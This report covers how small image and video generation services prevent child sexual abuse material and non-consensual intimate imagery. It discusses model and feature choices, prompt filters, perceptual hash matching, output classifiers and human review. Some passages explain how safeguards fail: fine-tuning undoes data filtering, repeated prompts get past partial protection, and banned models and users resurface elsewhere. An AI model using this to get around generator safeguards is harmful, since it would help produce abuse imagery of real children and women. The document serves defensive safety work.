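# Safety practices of small independent image and video generation services

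## Who the small providers are and what abuse they face

A generation service is a website or app that lets the public make images or video with a generative model, a program that has learned from a vast number of pictures how to produce new ones. The user types a prompt, a description of the picture they want, and gets a result in seconds or minutes. Large companies such as OpenAI and Google run the best-known services. Many others belong to small providers, which are independent companies of one to a few dozen people with no ties to a large platform or to a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced models). Runway and Stability AI are also independent, but they are not counted as small providers here because they train their own models and employ far more people.

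Two kinds of sexual abuse concern these companies most. One is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is images or video showing the sexual abuse or sexualisation of a child. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline that traces CSAM and works to remove it, published a study of AI-generated CSAM, *Harm without limits* (2026). The study's definition covers any CSAM that a generative system made or helped to make, including altered photographs of real abuse and wholly invented scenes.

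Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is nude or sexual images of a real person, made or shared without that person's consent, whether a camera or a model produced them. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) also includes threats to make or share such images. It avoids the common phrase "deepfake pornography" because campaigners object that "pornography" falsely implies consent. NCII overlaps with child sexual abuse material (CSAM), since a faked nude of a schoolgirl is both.

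### Three kinds of provider

General art generators sell pictures and clips for ordinary uses such as posters, portraits and game art. OpenDream, discussed in the next section, is one example. Nothing about these products suggests abuse, but a model that can draw people can usually draw them undressed unless someone prevents it.

Model-hosting sites let users upload models for others to download, and many also generate images on their own servers. The best-known is Civitai, a company in Boise, Idaho. These sites grew up around open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, run and modify, and around LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), small add-on files that adapt an existing model to one subject or style. Training a LoRA changes only the add-on, so a modest set of pictures and a home computer are enough. Most LoRAs are harmless, such as those that reproduce a drawing style, but others reproduce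 a particular person's face or a sexual act. According to Ding and colleagues, people have turned Stable Diffusion and Flux, two open-weight image models, into tens of thousands of variants designed for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), mostly of women. Hosting sites that also generate images let users with no technical skill use such files.

Nudify apps turn a photo of a clothed person into a nude or sexual image. An early one, DeepNude, had more than 95,000 active users in 2019. It could not produce images of men, and its makers had trained it only on pictures of women. The trade has since grown. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) counted more than 200 dedicated services and over 1,700 paid sellers who make deepfakes to order. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of nudification on the message board 4chan, cites an audit of 20 paid nudify websites whose features ranged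 from undressing the person to placing them in sexual positions.

Filters and moderators can make an art generator or a hosting site safer, but they can do little about a business whose product is the abuse. The law and the companies that supply such businesses have to deal with them. The categories overlap, though, because an art generator that accepts any photo and checks nothing will also work as a nudify app, however it is advertised.

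### The path of a request

Suppose a user wants a watercolour portrait based on a holiday photo. She signs up with an email address or an existing Google account, buys credits by card, uploads the photo and types a prompt. The provider's server queues the job and sends it to a rented cloud GPU, the kind of processor that runs these models. An open-weight model, perhaps with a LoRA attached, starts from the photo mixed with random noise and removes the noise in steps, each bringing the picture closer to the prompt. Without a photo, it would start from noise alone. The server saves the finished picture, shows it to the user and, on many sites, posts it in a public gallery.

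The operator can intervene at every stage.

| Stage | What the operator can check or refuse |
|---|---|
| Account | Ask for a confirmed address or proof of age; keep out people it has banned; restrict anonymous use |
| Payment | Require a card before opening the riskier features; cut off a paying customer who breaks the rules |
| Prompt | Refuse forbidden terms and combinations of terms, or score the whole text for its meaning |
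| Uploaded photo | Compare it with fingerprints of known abusive files; refuse pictures of children or of identifiable people; offer no uploads at all |
| Model and LoRAs | Pick a model with little ability to make sexual images; exclude LoRAs of real people |
| Output | Score the finished picture before the user receives it, and withhold it if it fails |
| Storage | Decide what to keep, for how long and who can open it |
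| Public gallery | Keep pictures private by default; review them before publication; take reports from viewers |

Refusing a request at the prompt costs almost nothing because the job never reaches the GPU. But a prompt check covers only the user's text, and an innocent sentence can accompany a harmful photo. Only a check on the output covers what the model produced, including sexual content that nobody requested, but by then the provider has paid for the computing and its own machine has made the picture.

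Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home faces none of these checks. Users of a hosted service never have a copy of the model, and every prompt, photo and result passes through the provider's servers, so even a tiny company has some control that the publisher of an open-weight model has given up. IWF analysts have seen committed offenders advise one another against using cloud-based generators for CSAM, for fear that the company could trace them, and some forums ban members who use one.

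### How the position differs from a frontier lab's

A lab that trains its own model can remove abusive pictures from the training data, teach the model to refuse certain requests and test it before release. A small provider usually hasn't trained its own model, so it inherits whatever its chosen model learned from its training data. Ding and colleagues cite research that found pornography, NCII or known CSAM in widely used image collections such as LAION-5B. Removing the CSAM would not be enough, because a model that has separately learned what children and sexual acts look like can combine the two. The provider is left to choose which model to use and what checks to put around it.

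Small providers also differ in how fast they can launch. A founder can download a model, rent a GPU and add ready-made login and payment forms within days, so a service can have thousands of users before anyone has written rules about what users may make. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, shorten the work further. In *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026), the IWF warns that agents automate the building and upkeep of illegal sites, and honest founders can use the same tools.

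Small providers also rely on other companies for most of what they need to operate. Ding and colleagues sort the technologies behind generated NCII into 11 categories, including app stores, search engines, advertising platforms, developer platforms and payment processors. The categories are meant to show where outsiders can intervene against abuse, but the firms in them can also put a five-person company out of business. A lab with its own data centres and legal department is better able to contest a supplier's decisions.

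A provider's size does not guarantee safety. In December 2025, users of X made thousands of sexualised images of women and girls with Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. xAI had far more money and staff than any small provider.

### Why generated CSAM harms children

Making generated CSAM often involves images of real abuse, though people sometimes defend it on the ground that no child was abused to make it. Offenders train LoRAs on photographs of real abuse, and the IWF has found such files, free to download, made from images of a woman it calls Olivia. Someone she trusted abused her between the ages of three and eight. She is now in her twenties, and anyone with the file can produce new scenes of her abuse. This adds to a fear that many survivors already have. In a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, nearly 70 per cent of survivors whose abuse had been recorded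 constantly feared being recognised by someone who had seen the pictures, and 30 per cent said it had already happened.

Other images are made from ordinary photos of children who have never been abused on camera. In *Generative AI (GAI)*, the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) counts more than 275 identified victims of generated CSAM in 2024 and 2025. In many of those cases, the offender was someone in the child's life. Some offenders use the images for blackmail, and NCMEC has dealt with cases in which the offender generated a nude image of a child who had refused to send one. In Britain, children filed 420 reports of faked sexual images of themselves in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those images may have been made with ordinary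 photo editing.

Pictures of children who do not exist are a harder case. The IWF argues that they strengthen sexual interest in children and may lead some viewers to contact abuse. It cites a 2021 survey by the Finnish organisation Protect Children, in which 44 per cent of 5,171 respondents said that viewing CSAM had made them think about seeking contact with a child, and 37 per cent said they had sought it. These figures are grounds for serious concern, but they concern CSAM in general rather than generated images, and a survey of this kind cannot separate the effect of viewing from the interest that led to it. The IWF also judges that there is no evidence for the rival idea that generated images give offenders a safe substitute.

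Whatever the outcome of that dispute, synthetic images make abuse harder to investigate. IWF analysts can often tell that an image is synthetic only because they know the victim and know that the scene never happened. An investigator without that knowledge may search for a child who does not exist or dismiss an image of a real child as synthetic. Defendants have begun to exploit this doubt by claiming that genuine evidence was AI-generated.

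A provider could not enforce a rule that allowed sexual pictures of "fictional" children, because its staff could not tell from a finished picture whether a real child's face had gone into the model.

### What the official figures count

The IWF counts finished material. In 2025 its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated items as realistic child sexual abuse, of which 4,586 were images and 3,443 were videos. In 2024 they had recorded 13 videos. The images made up about 1 per cent of the 449,298 abuse images that the hotline recorded that year, as the IWF notes in *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. The latest count covers still images only: Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, gives 6,310 for the first half of 2026. That is 38 per cent more than the IWF's published total for the whole of 2025. (Pandey uses a slightly lower total, 4,512, and so arrives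 at 40.)

Each of these items is a file that an analyst found and judged realistic enough to pass for a photograph. The counts do not measure the number of children, because one person may generate many files showing the same child. They also exclude material on private devices and encrypted networks, which analysts cannot reach. The counts do not show which tool made a picture, because makers can remove the data that would identify it. Since offenders prefer to run models at home, much of this material has probably never been on a small provider's servers. But some of it comes from commercial services. The IWF found subscription sites that offered customers a choice of ready-made models of children, some clearly based on known victims.

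NCMEC's figures are much larger, but they instead count reports to its CyberTipline. American companies must report suspected CSAM there when they become aware of it, and the public can also submit reports. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* puts the number of reports with some link to generative AI at 1.5 million for the year. More than 1.1 million came from Amazon, which had been scanning the data it uses to train models. NCMEC breaks down the remaining 400,000 or so separately.

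| What the AI-linked reports of 2025 concerned | Reports |
|---|---|
| Suspected CSAM in training data, found by Amazon | over 1,100,000 |
| CSAM in training data, found by other companies | over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing generated CSAM | over 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM with an uploaded file and a prompt | over 30,000 |
| Users applying AI to a CSAM file, with no prompt in the report | over 145,000 |
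| Other exploitation, for instance through chat | over 3,000 |
| Too little information to classify | over 200,000 |

At least 78 per cent of the 485,000 reports marked "Generative AI" in NCMEC's figures for the first half of 2025 did not concern generated material. Riana Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* (January 2026) draws on Bloomberg's reporting to show that Amazon filed 380,000 of them, none of which involved any. Amazon had also set its scan so loosely that many of the matches were false. The reporting form has a single "Generative AI" checkbox, which companies tick for very different reasons, but newspapers and senators took the total as evidence of a surge in generated images.

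The rows about users' conduct are more useful to a small provider. They total about 182,000 reports, and in about 175,000 of those the user uploaded a file to the AI tool. This suggests that uploads deserve at least as much attention as prompts. However, part of the imbalance may arise because software can recognise a known abusive file far more easily than a newly made picture.

Small services hardly appear in these statistics. More than 2,000 companies have registered to report to the CyberTipline, but just over 300 filed any reports in 2025, and five sent more than three quarters of all company reports. A provider that reported nothing may have had no abuse on its service, or may not have looked for it. Invoke AI, which makes image-generation software, is one smaller company that does appear. NCMEC lists it among a dozen companies that each filed at least 100 reports in 2025, more than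 half of which lacked enough information to work out where the offence took place.

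## Choosing the model and the features

The model a small provider chooses before launch, and what it lets users do with that model, largely determine how much abuse the service will later have to catch. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) gives some idea of the range, using figures that companies reported to Thorn, an American nonprofit that builds tools against child sexual abuse. In the year to April 2025, Civitai detected 338,292 prompts in which users tried to sexualise children, and 191 pieces of generated CSAM among its finished images. Invoke, which runs a hosted image generator, detected 3,302 such prompts. Metaphysic, which made photorealistic video for film studios, reported no CSAM.

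The companies produced these figures themselves, and Thorn did not audit them. Without user numbers, we cannot convert the figures into rates, and Invoke was not yet scanning its finished images. Still, differences between the products probably explain much of the gap.

Nobody outside Metaphysic could use its models. A studio supplied footage, Metaphysic's staff ran the models, and the studio received only the shots it had ordered. The contracts required the studio to guarantee that the footage contained nothing illegal and that the people in it had agreed to this use. Moderators checked every incoming and outgoing item. *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2024) notes that Metaphysic had not begun regular red teaming (attacking its own system to find weaknesses) because it thought its control over the data made this less pressing.

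A company that sells images to the public for a few cents each cannot pay someone to check them all, but it can leave out the features that attract the most abuse.

### The base model

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is the best-documented example of what a provider can inherit from a model. Runway released it in October 2022, building on work with a research group in Munich, and Stability AI supplied the computing power. Its training images came from LAION-5B, the nonprofit LAION's list of 5.8 billion links to captioned images on the web.

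In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of those links led to CSAM. After a tip from another researcher, he had searched the collection with PhotoDNA, Microsoft's software for recognising known pictures (Jones, 2023, *A widely used AI image training database contained explicit pictures of children*). He confirmed 1,008 working links to CSAM or likely CSAM. He scanned only LAION's data, so other public collections may contain such material too.

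The thousand links are a tiny share of the 5.8 billion, and they are only part of the problem. Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024) points out that Stable Diffusion 1.5 had also trained on adult sexual images and ordinary pictures of children, and that a model can combine the two.

LAION withdrew the list within a day of hearing about the report. It then compared the entries with about 16 million fingerprints of known material from the IWF and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and with Thiel's list. LAION (2024) announced the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024 and said it had removed 2,236 links, including Thiel's 1,008. Most of the other links were probably dead already. LAION also concluded that automatic filters alone could not keep CSAM out of a collection this large, and advised other researchers to obtain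 fingerprint lists from the hotlines.

Cleaning the list did not change models that had already been trained on it. According to a news report archived by the AI Incident Database, Thiel's study called for withdrawing every model built on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked proper safeguards. By September 2024 the original model had disappeared from Hugging Face, a large model-hosting site, and Thorn thought Runway had probably taken it down. Copies remained on GitHub and Civitai. Variants that hobbyists had trained further on adult sexual images were still the most popular means of making CSAM in the dark-web communities that Thorn studied. *Our Approach to Child Safety* (McDowell, 2026) says that Runway now considers child safety from model development onwards.

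A new service that avoids Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its variants loses little except the LoRAs made for them. But cleaner training data alone does not make a model safe. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 excluded the images that a classifier had scored as most sexual from its training data, and researchers still generated explicit images with it.

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested the opposite approach, removing pictures of children from the training data. They first tried more than 20 automatic methods for finding children in captioned pictures. The best found 94 per cent, which would leave millions of pictures of children in a collection of billions. They then trained models from scratch on filtered data and tried to make them produce pictures of a child wearing glasses, a lawful stand-in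 for CSAM. Human raters judged the results.

Filtering made the task harder, but at most 12 prompts were enough to succeed with high probability. The children in the pictures did look at least six years older than those from an unfiltered model. Someone with the model's files could cancel nearly all of the protection by training it further on 1,000 pictures of children. Filtering also made the models worse at ordinary uses, such as depicting playgrounds and young women.

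Partial protection fails against a patient user. If one attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. With r at 20 per cent, 12 attempts give a 93 per cent chance of at least one success. A person running the model at home can keep trying indefinitely, but a hosted service can close the account after two or three attempts that it recognises. A model with weak abilities in this area therefore gives more protection when the provider also enforces its rules.

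Finding out what a model's maker did about child safety takes only an email or an hour's reading, yet companies skip it. Mistral AI, a much larger firm than these services, got its image generator from Black Forest Labs, the maker of Flux. According to Portnoff and Simpson, Mistral had not confirmed what Black Forest Labs had done to limit the model's ability to produce CSAM.

### Adult content

A service that forbids all sexual content has to judge whether a picture is sexual. A service that allows sexual images of adults must also judge how old the person in each image looks, which is harder. Metaphysic said its software for detecting sexual content was about 95 per cent accurate and its age-estimation tools were generally less accurate. The difficulty remains if a service allows sexual content only in drawings. Civitai's moderators, for example, have struggled to apply a consistent standard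 to anime-style characters who look like children.

Even a service that bans all adult content needs more than a nudity filter, because a picture can sexualise a clothed child and the filter will let it through. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) warns that general filters for adult content may similarly miss signs specific to CSAM in training data.

A provider that bans adult images gives up the revenue from them, but it may not have been able to earn all of that revenue anyway, because some payment companies refuse such business and a model's licence may forbid it. In July 2025 Stability AI barred sexually explicit use of its models. Civitai announced in *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) that it was withdrawing Stability AI's core models from its generator and deleting fewer than 6,000 images.

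A provider that wants to allow adult content can switch it off by default and limit it to pictures made from text alone. The text-only limit stops users from turning photos of real people into adult content, but the provider still has to judge ages.

### Photo uploads and users' own models

Uploads let users put a real person in a generated image, and they featured in almost all of NCMEC's AI-linked reports about users' conduct in 2025. Civitai was permissive in other respects, but during the period Portnoff and Simpson cover, it did not let users upload pictures as a starting point for its hosted models. Invoke had not yet started checking uploads for known CSAM.

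Without uploads, a service cannot make portraits from a customer's photo, repair old family pictures or animate a still. A provider that wants to offer these features can accept uploads but refuse to return a sexual image made from any of them. This rule is easier to apply than one about consent, because staff do not have to find out who is pictured or what they agreed to. OpenAI also uses a classifier to spot pictures of minors and restricts edits to them.

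Accepting users' models is riskier still. Creţu and colleagues distinguish between people who can only type prompts and people who can alter the model. A hosted service's customers are normally in the first group, but they join the second if the service accepts their LoRAs or trains LoRAs for them. Those customers may then add back what the maker left out of the base model, even if the provider chose that model carefully.

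According to Civitai's figures, it removed 258 models optimised to produce CSAM and blocked 380 attempts to upload such models in the period to April 2025. It also had to deal with models of real people's faces. Moderation tools took up about a quarter of its development time and nearly a fifth of its payroll.

Civitai could not test new models before publishing them. It had considered running each upload on isolated machines with a fixed set of prompts and scanning the results, but it lacked the hardware. In 2024 it hoped to have a trial version of this testing later that year, and in 2025 it again expected one later that year.

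Thorn calls model hosting an "untapped" chokepoint because hosts do not consistently check models before making them available. A small provider can avoid most of this checking by offering a fixed menu of LoRAs that its staff have tried. Users then have fewer LoRAs to choose from, and the provider loses people who want to share their own models.

If a service must accept uploaded models, it can at least compare them with Thorn's list of fingerprints of models built to produce CSAM. Invoke does this and had found no matches by April 2025. That may mean that nobody tried to upload such a model, or that anyone who did used a file not on the list. Civitai keeps some models available only through its own generator, where its filters apply and users can't download the models.

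### The public gallery: OpenDream

A gallery of users' pictures is free advertising for a service, but it can also make one user's abusive images public. This happened at OpenDream, a site that described itself as an "AI art generator". The fullest account of the case is *OpenDream Claims to be an AI Art Platform* by Bellingcat, an investigative journalism group that came across the site in July 2024 through promotional posts on X.

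Anyone could open OpenDream's gallery without logging in. Within seconds of scrolling, the investigators saw sexualised pictures of young children and infants, some of which showed abuse. The gallery also displayed the users' prompts, which made it clear that the content was intentional. Other pictures were fakes of actors, singers, politicians and female streamers, many of them in bikinis. Google and Bing had indexed the pictures, so an image search for the site's name returned mostly CSAM.

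OpenDream opened as a free trial in early 2023 and in July added a pricing page that did not mention sexual content. By December 2023 it was selling plans that unlocked sexual prompts. The first obvious attempts at CSAM appear in archived copies of the gallery from around the same time. The site was now charging for the ability to make sexual images without checking any of the output, though the timing does not prove that the new plans attracted the abuse.

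In July 2024, OpenDream's two most expensive plans also gave access to models meant for sexual images and let customers hide their pictures from the gallery. Hiding a picture kept it from other visitors, who were the only people likely to notice and report it. The models were free to download, and the published descriptions of some mentioned their sexual capabilities, so OpenDream's operators could have known what they were installing.

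The business was small. Facebook posts in the name of a director of the Singapore company linked to the site offered the site for sale, first for $30,000 and later for $50,000. According to the posts, it made $2,000 to $3,000 a month, including $800 to $1,000 from advertising, and had 310 paying users in October 2023. Excluding advertising, that is roughly $4 to $6 a month per subscriber. This income would leave little money for moderators, but the site could have closed its gallery without hiring any.

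Bellingcat saw the first signs of moderation on OpenDream at the end of July 2024, after the pictures had been public for at least six months. At about the same time, the site's checkout page, run by the payment company Stripe, stopped working. Stripe, whose rules forbid pornography, would not comment on the account. In September, Google said it had terminated OpenDream's advertising account, which had supplied about a third of the site's income.

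On 11 September the site showed a notice that its account was suspended. It returned the next day without the remaining abusive pictures and with a disclaimer of responsibility for what users made. Its pricing page still offered private images from sexual prompts, although the upgrade button now led to a PayPal test page where nobody could pay. Nobody connected with the company answered Bellingcat's questions.

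The OpenDream case also shows a drawback of making every picture private. Bellingcat could investigate the service because its pictures were public. A service with a private gallery loses the visitors who might report abuse, so it has to check the pictures itself. A workable compromise is to keep pictures private by default and have a member of staff approve each one before it goes on display. The gallery will be smaller, but a few hundred good pictures will advertise the product just as well.

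### Free and anonymous use

OpenDream let anyone generate a few images a day for free. Most small services find customers through free trials, and a provider that requires a card to sign up will lose many people who only wanted to look. But banned users can replace a free account at no cost. Invoke found that banned users were returning under other accounts and began checking card fingerprints, which are codes that let a payment processor recognise a card without revealing its number.

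A provider can keep the free trial and still require a confirmed email address, limit daily jobs and reserve uploads for customers it can recognise again. Payment helps only because it makes a ban harder to evade. OpenDream's subscribers paid by card, and the site gave them more dangerous features and more privacy in return.

### Comparing the choices

| Choice | Risk it adds | Cost of leaving it out | Cheap restriction |
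|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 or a variant | Some CSAM in the training data, and a known record of abuse | LoRAs made for it | A newer model whose maker explains how it cleaned the data |
| Adult content | Staff or software must judge age in every sexual picture | Customers who would pay for it | Off by default; text prompts only |
| Photo uploads | Users can undress real people or alter existing CSAM | Portraits, photo repair, animated stills | No sexual results from any photo |
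| Users' models | Users add abilities that the provider left out | Variety; people who share models | A fixed menu of tested LoRAs |
| Public gallery | Abuse reaches strangers and search engines | Free publicity | Private by default; staff approve what goes on display |
| Free or anonymous use | Banned users return at no cost | Fewer people try the service | Confirmed address, daily limit, no uploads |

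The features are more dangerous in combination. Photo uploads are useful in a service that blocks sexual images, but combined with adult content they make a nudify app. When a service combines adult content with anonymous accounts and hidden pictures, nobody can notice a problem or ban the person responsible. A provider can therefore remove much of the risk by keeping certain features apart, and it will lose fewer customers than by dropping one entirely.

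### Do restrictions only send users elsewhere?

Many developers and hobbyists object that such restrictions achieve nothing, because anyone a service refuses can run an open-weight model at home. Good evidence supports this objection. Creţu and colleagues found that filtering training data gives no protection once people have the model's files, and the offenders the IWF monitors already prefer to use their own machines.

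Bans can also prompt users to save the banned models elsewhere. After Civitai announced in May 2025 that it would remove models of real people, users organised on the chat service Discord to copy them to Hugging Face. 404 Media reported the scale in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. But the files were still on a company's servers, and Hugging Face could have refused them too.

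The objection is weaker for people who are not committed offenders. People typed hundreds of thousands of the prompts that Civitai caught into a company's website, where staff could read them. Invoke told Thorn that it had not expected such attempts to be so frequent on a commercial service. Invoke sent 3,302 reports to NCMEC, and investigators would have had none of them if the same users had run a model on their own computers. Some of these people may have later installed a model themselves, but the figures cannot show how many. Installing one takes a suitable computer and some patience, and a teenager who wants a fake nude of a classmate may have neither.

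The effects of the abuse also change when it moves to someone's own computer. The pictures may still do great harm, but they do not appear in image searches for an art website, as OpenDream's did, and no company earns subscription revenue from them.

Restrictions affect sellers as well as users. Dan Sexton, the IWF's chief technology officer, told Bellingcat that the people behind such sites want to make money and would try something else if this became harder. OpenDream's operators appear to have had other ventures, including an online casino review site.

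## Detecting child sexual abuse material

Leaving out risky features reduces the number of attempts to make CSAM, but any service that can generate images of people will still receive some. To detect them, a provider can screen the prompt, compare uploaded pictures with lists of known abusive files, score the finished picture before the user sees it, and have a person look at whatever the software flags.

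### Screening prompts

The simplest screen is a list of forbidden words and word combinations, but it ignores context. If the list forbids "teen", it will block a request for a youth orchestra poster, but if the word is allowed, the list will miss requests that any human reader would refuse. A provider can use the list for the most obvious cases and pass all other prompts to a text classifier, a model that scores the whole prompt.

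Civitai does both. According to Portnoff and Simpson, its classifier also uses the user's previous prompts, because a request that looks innocent alone may be one step in an attempt to generate something forbidden. Civitai warns users when its filters first flag a possible attempt, and suspends the accounts of those who persist. In the year to April 2025 it showed 1,691,460 warnings, five for every prompt it eventually counted as an attempt to sexualise a child. Some of the people warned must have changed their minds and others had probably done nothing wrong, but the figures do not separate the two groups.

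Invoke relied on prompt screening alone. It set its filter to err towards false alarms and told Thorn that it had not yet found an abusive prompt that the filter had missed. This is weak evidence that the filter worked, since Invoke was not scanning the finished pictures, which would have revealed most misses. Before switching to a new filter, Invoke ran it alongside the old one so that staff could compare the results, a practice worth copying.

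Ready-made text classifiers may not suit image prompts. *Protect your platform with CSAM Detection*, from the moderation software company Hive, describes a classifier that Thorn developed and Hive offers. Its categories include sextortion (blackmail with sexual images), access to children and discussion of abuse, and Hive recommends it for chats, comments and messages. Image prompts are usually strings of descriptive phrases, so a provider should test such a classifier on its own past prompts before paying for a year's use.

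### Matching uploads with known files

Hash matching compares a short fingerprint of a file, called a hash, with the fingerprints of files that analysts have already confirmed as CSAM. A cryptographic hash identifies only exact copies, because changing a single pixel produces a completely different fingerprint. A perceptual hash also finds copies that someone has resized, compressed or slightly edited. One simple version works like this:

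1. The software shrinks the picture to a grid nine pixels wide and eight high and removes the colour, leaving 72 brightness values.
2. It compares each pixel with its right-hand neighbour and writes 1 if the left one is brighter and 0 if it is not. Eight comparisons in each of eight rows give a string of 64 bits.
3. It counts the positions at which this string differs from each string on the list. That count is the distance between the two pictures.
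4. If the distance to any listed string is no greater than a chosen threshold, say 10, the software reports a match.

A compressed copy of a picture differs from its original in only a few of these comparisons. Two unrelated pictures typically differ in about 32 of the 64.

A threshold that seems strict can still produce many false matches when the hash list is long. If the bits were random, two unrelated 64-bit strings would differ by 10 bits or fewer in about one in 100 million comparisons. But the list that NCMEC shares with companies held more than 12.1 million hashes at the end of 2025, so about one innocent upload in nine would match at least one of them. Lowering the threshold from 10 to 5 would cut this to about one in 180,000, but would miss more altered copies.

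Longer hashes make false matches less likely. PDQ, a hashing method that Meta released as free software, uses 256 bits. But real pictures are not random, and those with plain backgrounds or black bars can still have similar hashes. Thorn's *Safer Match*, a paid hash-matching service, adjusts for black bars and for hashes that often produce false matches.

Hash matching works because offenders share the same files for years. Pictures of one child have circulated for two decades and appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions to NCMEC. NCMEC analysts review a file at least three times before adding it to the shared list, so a close match is strong evidence that an image is known abuse material.

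Hash matching cannot find a newly generated picture, because no analyst has seen that picture or a near copy of it. The hash records where a picture is light and dark, not what it depicts, so a new scene of abuse will normally be as far from every listed hash as a holiday photo is, even if it shows a known victim's face. As partial exceptions, hash matching can match an output that differs only slightly from a known file the user uploaded, or an uploaded generated picture that a hotline has already listed.

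*Today, the internet is Safer* (Thorn, 2026) reports that in 2025, companies using Thorn's Safer software found 1,458,545 files that matched known CSAM, while the software's classifiers flagged more than 3.84 million as possibly new. Hash matching alone would therefore have missed up to 72 per cent of the suspected files, though the true share is probably lower because some of the classifiers' flags must have been false alarms.

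### Scoring the finished pictures

An image classifier scores each picture for a category such as nudity, and the provider blocks pictures that score above a threshold it chooses. To find new CSAM, a provider can combine a classifier for sexual content with one that estimates age. Civitai uses detectors it built itself to scan the outputs of its hosted models for signs of minors and for sexual or mature content. It put the detectors' accuracy at 75 to 80 per cent.

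Alternatively, a provider can buy a classifier trained on confirmed CSAM. Thorn's classifier, supplied through Hive, sorts pictures into CSAM, pornography and harmless content, and its training data came partly from the CyberTipline. A small provider could not build such a classifier itself because it cannot lawfully collect the pictures needed to train it. *Safer Enterprise*, the fuller version of Thorn's software, also labels whether the people in a suspect picture are clothed, how mature they appear and whether the content is sexual.

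A detector that combines a sexual-content classifier with an age classifier misses an abusive picture if either one fails. If the first catches 95 per cent of abusive pictures, the second catches 80 per cent, and their errors are unrelated, the combined detector catches 76 per cent (0.95 × 0.80).

Age is usually harder to detect than nudity, as Metaphysic found with its own tools. Nudity is visible in a picture, but nobody can tell by looking whether a person is a month under 18 or a month over. A generated person has no date of birth to check the estimate against, and cartoon styles give adults childlike proportions.

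A provider can compensate for errors in age estimation with a wide safety margin, but it will refuse more lawful pictures. If an estimator's errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of four years, it would classify a 15-year-old as 18 or older 23 per cent of the time. If the service refused sexual pictures of anyone who appeared younger than 25, it would miss a 15-year-old less than 1 per cent of the time. It would also refuse half of the sexual pictures of 25-year-olds and about a tenth of those of 30-year-olds.

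A service that bans all sexual content depends less on age estimates. It can block a picture on its sexual-content score alone, and needs to estimate age only to detect sexualised pictures of clothed children and to decide which blocked pictures staff should review first.

### Why most alarms may be false

Even a good classifier produces many false alarms when the material it detects is rare. Suppose a service makes 10,000 pictures a day, 10 of which are CSAM, and its classifier catches 95 per cent of the CSAM and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other pictures. On an average day, it would correctly flag 9.5 pictures and wrongly flag about 100, so fewer than one in eleven alarms would be genuine.

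If the classifier wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of innocent pictures, there are about 10 false alarms a day and roughly half of all alarms are genuine. In general, if p is the share of pictures that are abusive, s the share of those that the classifier catches and f its false positive rate, then the share of alarms that are genuine is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

The assumed rate of 1 in 1,000 may be much too high for an ordinary art generator. Safer's customers processed 415.4 billion files in 2025, and the software marked 5.3 million of them, about 1 in 78,000, as known or suspected CSAM. Those customers include many kinds of platform, so their rate is only a rough guide for a generator. The table applies both rates to the same service.

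| Share of pictures that are abusive | False positive rate | CSAM caught per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |
| 1 in 78,000 | 1% | 0.12 | 100 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 78,000 | 0.1% | 0.12 | 10 | 1.2% |

At the lower rate of abuse, moderators would see a genuine case about once every eight days, after 80 or even 800 false alarms. People who see almost nothing but false alarms may stop looking carefully.

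The provider can improve these odds without a better classifier by using what it knows about its users. If 100 of 1,000 pictures from accounts whose earlier prompts triggered warnings are abusive, the same classifier, with its 1 per cent false positive rate, gives 95 correct alarms and 9 false ones. A prompt filter therefore makes the output classifier more useful, even when it does not block the request. The provider can set a lower alarm threshold for suspicious accounts and a higher one for everyone else.

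A single accuracy figure is little help here, because it doesn't separate misses from false alarms. In the first example, a classifier that never flagged anything would be right about 99.9 per cent of the pictures and would catch no CSAM. For the same reason, neither Civitai's 75 to 80 per cent nor Metaphysic's 95 per cent for sexual content can go into the formula. If Civitai's classifier wrongly flagged one innocent picture in five, the service in the example would have 2,000 false alarms a day. A buyer should ask the vendor for the catch rate and the false positive rate separately, and ask whether both were measured on generated pictures.

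Video increases false alarms because software normally checks several frames of each clip. With ten frames and a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent per frame, almost 1 per cent of innocent clips would trigger an alarm if the errors were unrelated. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the real figure would be lower. A provider can require several suspicious frames before it sends a clip for review, but it may then miss a brief abusive scene.

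### Confirmation by a person

Software can block a suspicious picture immediately, but a person should look at it before the company accuses a user of a serious crime. Runway's staff review everything its systems flag, according to McDowell. OpenAI reviews every flagged image and video, including those that match a known hash, to reduce the burden on the police. Human review can also matter legally, because American courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a reported file that nobody at the company has viewed.

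Reporting large numbers of matches may help little if the reports lack useful detail. Amazon's AI division went from an average of 84 reports a day about its training data in 2024 to more than 2,000 a day in the first half of 2025. Investigators could do almost nothing with the reports, which NCMEC told Pfefferkorn contained neither the files nor their hashes.

For the service in the first example, checking 110 alarms at half a minute each would take just under an hour a day. A two-person company could manage that, though the work is distressing and someone has to do it at weekends too. At a million pictures a day with the same error rates, checking would take about 90 hours a day.

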